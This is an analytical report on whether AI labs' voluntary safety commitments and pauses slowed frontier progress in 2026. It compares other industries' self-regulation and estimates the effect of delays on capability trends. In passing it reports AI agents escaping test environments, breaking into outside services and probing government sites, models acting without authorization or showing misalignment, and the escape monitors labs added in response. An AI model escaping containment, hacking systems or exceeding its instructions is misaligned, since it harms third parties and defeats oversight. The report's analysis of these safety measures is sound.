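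OpenAI has also rewritten its promises. Its first framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk stayed "critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 version added an exception tied to competitors' actions. A company that can rewrite its promises rarely needs to break them, so counting only broken promises makes the industry look more reliable than it is.

The Seoul commitments are harder for one company to rewrite than its own policy, because 20 companies made them to governments. The promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks has no exception for cases where rivals are developing one. If Anthropic developed such a model because its competitors were doing so, it could comply with its own policy and still break its promise to those governments. But each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, so it could avoid an open breach by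 raising them.

### The chemical industry

Other industries have made voluntary promises for much longer. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies feared strict new laws. In 1988 the main US trade association required its members to join a program called Responsible Care. Members promised to keep improving in health, safety and environmental protection, and to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling emergencies.

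King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic emissions from members' and nonmembers' plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for plant size and industry. The industry as a whole became cleaner, but members improved more slowly than nonmembers. Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were also more likely to join. Using a different method, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program.

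The program lacked effective sanctions. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it had not done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. In those years it also didn't require outside inspections or publish each company's results. A polluter could therefore benefit from the program's reputation without paying for cleaner plants. Members did better where their own interests were at stake. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the program reduced accidents, which destroy a company's equipment and injure its workers, whereas routine pollution mostly harms neighbors.

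### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators went much further after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. They promised to let institute teams, including staff from competing companies, inspect their plants regularly and to fix the problems the teams found. The institute grades each plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives, but not to the public.

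Safety improved a great deal. Emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. Government rules also became stricter after the accident, so the improvement was not all due to the institute. The institute has also missed serious problems, including a large hole that acid ate in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers found the hole in 2002.

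Rees (1994) called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers. The industry's mutual insurer made membership of the institute a condition of coverage, so a company that left would have had trouble insuring its plants.

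Even so, pressure from other companies worked best when a regulator backed it. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute had criticized management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's board that its management had failed, and the two top executives soon left. Companies had a reason to watch one another because they shared liability, and the regulator's power to close a plant made their warnings harder to ignore.

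### Flu research

The closest parallel to a pause in AI development comes from biology. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that such a virus could escape or that someone might copy the work to make a weapon. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers promised to stop such experiments for 60 days.

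The pause lasted just over a year, about six times as long as the researchers had promised, and no breach is publicly known. In January 2013 they declared it over for countries that had settled their safety rules. Researchers who worked in the United States or with American funding waited for new government guidelines, which followed within weeks.

Several things made the promise easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and their other flu research could continue. Most importantly, governments paid for much of the research. The American government, which had funded both groups, was writing new rules, so a researcher who broke the pause would have risked future grants. The pause was also narrow. In 2013 many of the same researchers proposed similar experiments with another bird flu virus, H7N9, and in 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such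 work on flu and two other viruses. That funding pause lasted three years and didn't depend on anyone's promise.

### What to expect of promises about pace

AI companies have been less likely to keep promises that required larger sacrifices. They published most of their promised safety reports, though sometimes weeks late. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute would have been a real sacrifice, and by all accounts the company didn't keep it. Anthropic's promise to pause could have made it lose its place in the race, and the company withdrew the promise before it applied. These are only a few cases, but the chemical industry's experience fits the same pattern, which the theory of the race also predicts. Promises about pace require some of the largest sacrifices, so companies will probably keep them less often than the promises that Wang and colleagues scored.

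A company that wants to speed up again is more likely to rewrite its promise than to break it openly. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a change no later than the day it takes effect, so a rival that had slowed down in return might get no warning. A promise that a company could weaken only after several months' notice would be more useful, because rivals could respond before they fell behind.

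Companies are more likely to keep to short pauses that have a fixed end and are announced as they begin. The flu researchers knew what they were giving up when they made their promise, whereas Anthropic in 2023 did not know how much it would have to give up, or when. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining and its 14-day wait before new models assist AI research are closer to the flu pause, so it will probably keep to them. The flu pause also suggests that a short commitment can last longer than planned if the expected rules are late.

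The nuclear operators are the better model for slowing progress over years, but AI companies have little of what made the operators' system work. No law makes one developer pay for another's accident, no insurer requires developers to accept inspections by their peers, and the White House Accord has no penalties. AI companies do share the operators' fear that a disaster caused by one company could bring strict rules for all of them. Chemical companies had the same fear after Bhopal, but without sanctions it didn't make them cut pollution faster than companies that had promised nothing.

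## Pauses, delays and withheld models

Developers held models back before any of them had published a safety framework. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for almost nine months, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Anthropic finished the first version of Claude in 2022 and decided not to release it, partly to avoid intensifying competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when it was no longer far ahead of publicly available models. Holding Claude back affected which company set off the race, but it may have delayed the race by only a few months.

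OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it tested the model and trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but Microsoft was already using GPT-4 in Bing by February. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reported. It wanted to run more safety tests because a developer can't take back parameters that people have downloaded. The Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K2 that same week, and OpenAI released its model in August.

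In all four cases the developer already had the model, and the delay mainly affected the public. The developer's researchers could keep using the model and start on the next one.

### Models for selected customers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The newest version, announced in November, comes as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore sells most of the model's abilities to anyone but withholds a less restricted version.

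Despite the restriction, Anthropic used Mythos Preview in its own research, where it achieved the 52-fold speedup in training a small model that same April. No incident prompted the restriction. Anthropic's framework at the time required a delay only in situations that depended on rivals, so the company was probably making a judgment about this model rather than keeping a promise.

OpenAI took similar steps. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were giving some models to select partners first and slowing the release of others, "but neither is stopping".

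### OpenAI's summer halt

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused several kinds of work for different lengths of time, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

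By August 18, OpenAI had resumed some work, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were also on hold until they met stricter security requirements. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The break-in was the main reason OpenAI paused training, at least at first. Altman said it had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI gave a second reason in August, when it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI's framework had required safeguards during the development of models at that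 level since April 2025.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of an earlier promise slowing training. OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to Astra because of the possible Critical rating, and jobs that didn't meet them had to wait. How much the promise added to the delay is uncertain, because OpenAI had already stopped some of this work after the break-in and might have tightened security anyway. 杨 reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that Altman also said no single event was decisive, and that several research findings had shown that models were gaining capabilities faster than expected and were misaligned to varying degrees.

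Altman still expected to release new models soon despite the pause, which he said would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by September 11, within five weeks of the warning about its cyber capability. 杨 reported that OpenAI's executives gave no estimate of how long the new security procedures would delay later models.

Some of the new safeguards will keep using some of OpenAI's compute. Automated systems now monitor its most capable models during reinforcement learning and alert staff to suspicious behavior. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute the monitored models use. With a fixed number of chips, a training run can then produce about 17% fewer attempts at problems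 in the same time. A developer whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would need about ten weeks of growth to make up for this.

Some Chinese internet users suspected that OpenAI was using safety to explain a disappointing training run, 刘 reported, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were right. OpenAI's investors were already unhappy that its revenue had grown only 18% from the first quarter to the second, much more slowly than Anthropic's. This pressure gave the company a reason to avoid an unnecessary pause, but also a reason to find a respectable explanation if a run had gone badly.

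### Anthropic's unannounced pause

According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic tied the pause to two incidents reported that July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions while the UK AI Security Institute was testing its cyber abilities.

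If Anthropic's pause lasted at least three weeks and had ended by the time the company disclosed it, the pause began before Anthropic said it didn't need one. That statement might still have been narrowly true if Anthropic was pausing for a different kind of problem. But Nolan found the two companies' accounts similar. Both companies blamed reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue a high score in ways its developers never intended.

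During this period Anthropic built a system that stops a task if the model appears to be trying to escape its test environment. It also cut most of its computing clusters' outgoing internet connections. It had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably paused some training at the same time in August, but this was not mutual restraint. In the repeated games described earlier, a company slows down because it sees its rival slowing down. OpenAI couldn't respond to Anthropic's pause because Anthropic disclosed it only afterwards.

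Nolan reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' July statement with both pauses. The statement may have made pausing more acceptable, but it didn't ask companies to stop, and both companies tied their pauses to incidents. The pseudonymous commentator Roon, who called the pauses a possible success for the statement, hoped that companies would act "proactively" next time.

### OpenAI's September halt

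At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Two weeks later OpenAI halted training again on its own.

OpenAI announced on September 25 that it had paused training of its latest models. The more likely cause is the escape of an internal research model from a restricted training environment on September 20. The escape had happened only five days earlier, and OpenAI's own incident report linked it to the pause, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The timing also suggests a second possible cause. Hours before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites that summer, according to AsiaOne's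 *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

OpenAI said it would restart training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems appeared. It set no date for resuming and judged for itself when it had met this condition. Fifty-three days after announcing the halt, on November 17, it published its safety report for GPT-6.2. Either it had resumed training well before then, or it had already done most of GPT-6.2's training before the halt, which mainly affected later models.

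The halt may also have had a commercial benefit. Earlier in September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because customers' use of Astra was straining its supply of compute. If some of the chips from the halted training runs could serve those customers, OpenAI lost less by pausing than it would have with chips to spare. The shortage didn't necessarily cause the halt, since an escape five days earlier is enough to explain it.

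### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

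OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 after testing it and finding it inadequate, without a break-in or escape forcing the decision. Safety commitments are supposed to make companies do this. In August, OpenAI had publicly said it would require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and the decision fits that promise. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged the model against it, so outsiders can't say how far short GPT-6.1 fell.

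OpenAI never gave GPT-6.1 a new launch date and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the new model's safety report, came out between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due, depending on which day in October had been planned. The delay in capability may have been shorter, because GPT-6.2 may be stronger than GPT-6.1. Cancelling a launch also doesn't by itself prevent a company's staff from using the model for research.

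By withholding the model, OpenAI still gave up a chance to take the lead. It was only one point behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis' index in late October, so even a small improvement might have been enough. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 on November 9, eight days before OpenAI published its report on GPT-6.2.

On September 28, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares this documentation with the safety cases that aviation and nuclear power companies write, but treats those industries' level of rigor as a distant goal. Under such a rule, developers would need evidence of safety to continue a run, instead of being free to continue until something went wrong.

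### Pausing without knowing what rivals do

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI complained in November that it had acted alone in pausing both training and evaluation of its most capable models, which hurt its competitive position. It argued that a developer that holds back by itself can lose ground. OpenAI had no common rules from which to learn what standards its rivals had to meet. If several companies followed the same rules, each would have a better idea of what the others would do before deciding whether to continue its own work.

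The complaint is reasonable, because when OpenAI paused in the summer, it had no public sign that Anthropic was pausing too. Rivals had the same problem with OpenAI. In September, OpenAI gave no date for resuming training and no measurable test of its safeguards, so a competitor that wanted to match the halt would not have known how long to wait.

In the same November proposal, OpenAI wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. It wanted companies to keep competing under common safety standards.

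### Anthropic's November measures

Anthropic's next slowdown was planned. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters from theft. Amodei stressed that no incident or credible suspicion of one had caused the delay. Other research and development continued, and Anthropic will postpone the run again if it isn't satisfied by January.

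This delay is hard to classify as the result of either a promise or an incident. Anthropic's February framework required a delay only if the company had a clear lead or its rivals were all careful. Amodei wrote instead that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for the next generation of models than it could then meet. Anthropic was therefore waiting until it could meet a new standard it had set itself. It could lower that standard just as easily, though doing so would be embarrassing after Amodei's public statement.

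StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A reader asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using the time and compute for their post-training, in which case it would have waited anyway. Another reader replied that if the company were secretly racing ahead, someone would probably expose it. That reply is more convincing if the company lied outright than if the pause merely fit its schedule, which employees might not consider worth reporting.

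OpenAI released GPT-6.2 during Anthropic's delay. Anthropic could go without a new model for a while because it had just released Fable 5.2. On November 30, it announced that it was pausing general releases of more advanced models until its filters against misuse improved.

Under the third measure, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. During the wait, staff can still use the new model for safety research and older models for capability research. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. According to Reuters, Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

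The rule may not have slowed Anthropic so far. It applies only when the company finishes a new frontier model, and pretraining of the next one won't start before January. It could apply sooner if Anthropic makes a much better model by giving an existing one more reinforcement learning. If the company would have spent part of those 14 days testing the new model anyway, the rule will delay research by less than 14 days.

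### Whether 14 days is enough

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the gaps between American developers are short. He also says these developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay had stopped all of Anthropic's progress instead of only pretraining, it would have used up 12% to 23% of such a lead.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the shorter wait would gain little time. He supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. He considers this estimate generous, because it assumes that nothing improves during each wait and because fewer than six generations may remain. He had previously compared Amodei's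 plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near a cliff, and he now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

Amodei compares the pretraining delay with the gap between companies, while Häggström compares the research wait with the time needed to make AI safe. Six weeks can be a large sacrifice for a company in the race even if it is far too little time to make AI safe.

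By the same arithmetic, six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to a longer delay, 360 to 540 days. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will too. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. He supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

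Amodei rejects stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely. One reply to StanislavKrym illustrates this reasoning with hypothetical probabilities. If the future has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI and a 60% chance when a rival does, then the chance would be 60% if Anthropic stopped, because a rival would certainly be first.

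With those numbers, and assuming a joint slowdown would be perfectly safe, stopping would still be the better choice if it had more than a 50% chance of persuading the whole industry to slow down. But this threshold assumes that Anthropic is certain to win if it continues, which is unrealistic given that its lead was a single point in October. If it has only an even chance of winning, continuing gives a 70% chance that things go well, and stopping needs only a 25% chance of starting a joint slowdown. The disagreement therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, how likely it is to win, and how others would respond if it stopped.

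Lifland takes a position between the two. He calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice for a longer one. His group estimated a two-week delay in the full automation of AI research. This is much shorter than Häggström's 84 days, probably in part because full automation would come well before a loss of control. But Lifland agrees with Häggström that much more time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China.

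### Releases, training and research

The table sorts the cases by what the developer delayed and why. An "event" is an incident that had already happened, and a "promise" is a public commitment the developer had made before the delay.

| Case | What the developer delayed | How long | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Release | Several months | Fear of intensifying competition |
| GPT-4, 2022 | Release | About seven months | Safety testing |
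| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Release | Several weeks | Safety testing |
| Claude Mythos models, from April 2026 | General release | Still restricted | Fear of misuse |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Training and some research | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Event, then also a promise |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training | Several weeks | Event |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training | No end date announced | Event |
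| GPT-6.1 Astra, October 2026 | Release | Cancelled; successor up to seven weeks later | Failed tests, in line with a promise |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Pretraining | At least six weeks | New internal standard |
| Anthropic's more advanced models, November 2026 | General release | Until misuse filters improve | New internal standard |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, from November 2026 | Use of new models in capability research | 14 days per model | New promise |

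Promises made in advance played a part in only two of the cases, both at OpenAI. One slowed work on Astra after the break-in had already stopped much of it, and the other helped keep GPT-6.1 off the market. Incidents caused the three training halts between July and September. In the table, only Anthropic's November measures slowed training or research without an incident. But the company announced them as it adopted them, so they don't yet show whether it would keep such a promise if a rival were pulling ahead.

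Halts that follow incidents are better than none, but rivals can't plan around them, and they begin only after a model has done something dangerous. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Of these measures, only the 14-day wait lets rivals know in advance when Anthropic will hold back and for how long.

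## Whether overall progress slowed

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training three times between July and September 2026. If those halts slowed the whole industry, the best models should have improved more slowly afterwards. No industry-wide measure shows a clear slowdown, and some show progress speeding up. But the halts were short, and the measures are too coarse to reveal a delay of a few weeks.

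### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

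A simple version of this curve gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model's chance of success is 80% on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR's contractors start without any background, so someone who already knew the project would need less time than they do. The tasks are self-contained and mostly about software, and a computer can check the answers, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any two hours of office work.

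In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR needed the new set because the old tasks had become too easy for the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the old tasks "nearly saturated" early in the year, and from May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

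In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 2.9 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would mean that growth has since slowed by about a fifth. But METR's previous set of tasks had given 109 days, or 3.6 months, for the same period and many of the same models, so a change of tasks can move the estimate about as much as the apparent slowdown. Recent growth is still much faster than the average since 2019, which corresponds to a doubling time of 196 days.

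The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons, however, rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. At the current doubling time, that interval covers about seven and a half months of progress, so a six-week delay to one model would be hard to detect.

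Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours, whereas OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work imply about 12 and 9 minutes, if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts had implied. Those months include OpenAI's summer halt, so this is the closest thing to a visible slowdown, although Naam compares the growth only with forecasts and doesn't show that it was slower than before.

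### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster in 2026. Pachocki puts the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and newer models have gone below 0.8. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as before.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

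A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that capability accelerated sevenfold. Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) and METR's index (MCI) don't show the same break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use multiple output tokens, the text they write while working on a task. Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

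The acceleration may also be a one-time catch-up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026 it produced a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary improvements at once, then quickly scaled up with chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this, but it fits the long flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If so, the fall in loss will slow once OpenAI has caught up, and people could easily credit the slowdown to safety commitments.

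Some of the break could be measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. That could distort the early part of the record, but it happened too long before February 2026 to explain the break. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact.

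The summer and autumn halts would hardly show in the record, because even at the new rate log-perplexity falls by only 0.006 in two weeks and 0.018 in six weeks. The chart also places models by what Raschka labels the release or evaluation date. If OpenAI finishes a model on time but releases it a month late, the decline in log-perplexity can look slower even though training hasn't changed.

### Intervals between releases

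OpenAI's releases became less frequent. Judging by the models named on METR's page, OpenAI went from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 by about early May 2026, which is four new version numbers in about 24 weeks, or one every six weeks. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by September 11, and OpenAI published its safety report for GPT-6.2 on November 17, at least nine and a half weeks later.

The longer interval is mostly due to OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 in mid-October as planned. If it had, the two intervals would have been about five weeks each. Anthropic's releases show no similar gap, since Claude Opus 5.5 was available in October and Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's pause in general releases may lengthen its next interval, but by December 5 only 26 days had passed since Fable 5.2.

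One long interval between models at one company is weak evidence about the overall pace of progress. GPT-6.2 had a far lower pretraining loss than GPT-5.2, and a developer that releases fewer models with bigger improvements can progress as fast as before.

### What a delay is worth

The doubling time roughly converts calendar time into capability. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so a complete halt of d days prevents d/110 of a doubling. A six-week halt prevents about 0.38 of a doubling, and since 2^0.38 is about 1.30, the time horizon would have grown by about another 30% in those six weeks without the halt.

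| Complete halt | Doublings missed | Growth in time horizon missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.03 | 2% |
| 14 days | 0.13 | 9% |
| Six weeks | 0.38 | 30% |
| 60 days | 0.55 | 46% |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 77% |

A complete six-week halt would have left the best model with a time horizon of about 21 hours on a day when it would otherwise have had one of 27 hours. At this rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

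These figures assume that all progress stops, which hasn't happened at any company. Anthropic's six-week delay covers only pretraining. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a delay slows overall progress by two or three days, which corresponds to about 2% of time horizon.

A study of open-weight models suggests that the lost progress could be larger. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared reasoning models with the same pretraining loss and found that their capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If the same share applied to Anthropic's time horizon, and pretraining brought no gains for six weeks, the company would miss about 0.18 of a doubling, or 14%. The actual shortfall should be smaller, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their pretraining methods during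 the delay.

The 9% figure for Anthropic's 14-day wait is an upper bound for a different reason. Researchers can still use earlier models during the wait. If the new model would make research 20% faster than its predecessor does, then in 14 days without it, researchers do work that would take 11.7 days with it. They lose 2.3 days, or about 1.5% of time horizon. Even if the new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose only seven days, or about 4.5%. The losses add up when the rule applies to one model after another, which is why the AI Futures Project's estimate for a repeated 14-day wait is as long as two weeks.

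A pause at one company also delays the industry less than it delays that company. If Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks while a rival two weeks behind kept its pace, the rival would reach each new level of capability two weeks after Anthropic would have, so the frontier would be at most two weeks late. The leading companies are so close together that a halt by one may barely affect a measure that tracks the best model.

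### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Researchers would ideally measure a commitment's effect by comparing companies that made it with similar companies that didn't, but frontier developers don't provide a good comparison group. The leaders of four developers endorsed slower development on the same day, and any company that held back could have changed its rivals' behavior too. Chinese developers didn't join the White House Accord, but they face chip controls that American companies don't.

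Comparing one American company with another is also risky, because their progress has sped up at different times. In late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out on the running comment page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes and reached Anthropic later. If technical changes can double one company's pace a year before they affect another's, a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2027 wouldn't prove that the 14-day wait had worked.

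Comparing a company before and after a commitment doesn't isolate the commitment's effect, because other things change too. Throughout 2026, compute kept growing and AI did more of the research. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled covers the year to October 2026, which includes the company's summer pause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. A pause of several weeks could have slowed progress by an amount far too small to detect within that range.

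How fast Anthropic would have progressed without a pause is also uncertain, because AI's contribution to research is changing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be adding to researchers' work if it has doubled the overall pace. Training compute supplies part of the progress, so methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast as before. If research labor and compute for experiments matter equally, labor would have to rise by the square of that, about four to nine times. Researchers also find the easier improvements first, so Cotra guesses that sustaining the doubled pace now takes about ten times the labor. With AI's help growing this quickly, progress might have accelerated had there been no pause, so a flat trend could hide a slowdown.

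Public measures also miss unreleased models. METR's time-horizon trend covers public models, and OpenAI's loss record includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2. The gap between public and unreleased models may be small at Anthropic. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) interpreted two unnamed models on METR's chart of Anthropic's models as other versions of public models from the same dates. They differed from the public versions by about three weeks of progress. This is one forum user's reading of a partly redacted chart, and the gap would grow if Anthropic withheld its next models for longer.

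The newest commitments are too recent to appear in the data. Anthropic announced its waiting period and pretraining delay on November 30, after METR published its time-horizon update on November 20 and OpenAI published its loss record on November 22. Pretraining won't start before January, and the resulting model will need months of training and tests before anyone outside the company can measure it. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and sometimes publishes much later.

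A moderate speed limit would take even longer to detect. If it lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 to 4.5 months, time horizons after six months would be about 21% shorter than without it, a difference well within the uncertainty for a single model. After 18 months they would be half as long, but by then companies might have changed their methods, their chips and the commitment itself.

### No effect, or faster still without them

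The 2026 figures show rapid growth, but that alone doesn't establish whether safety commitments slowed progress. The commitments may have had no effect, or progress might have been even faster without them.

The argument that the commitments had no effect is that they required little. The White House Accord doesn't limit speed, the summer halts left much research running, and developers kept buying chips. Incidents caused all three training halts, so developers would probably have lost much of that time even without the commitments.

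Even so, commitments probably had some effect. OpenAI's earlier promises contributed to delaying work on Astra and withholding GPT-6.1, so its progress was probably a little slower than it would have been without them. If the company had stopped all work during its two-week summer halt, it would have missed about 9% of time horizon, but it stopped only some of its work. There is no comparable evidence that commitments prevented a much larger acceleration.

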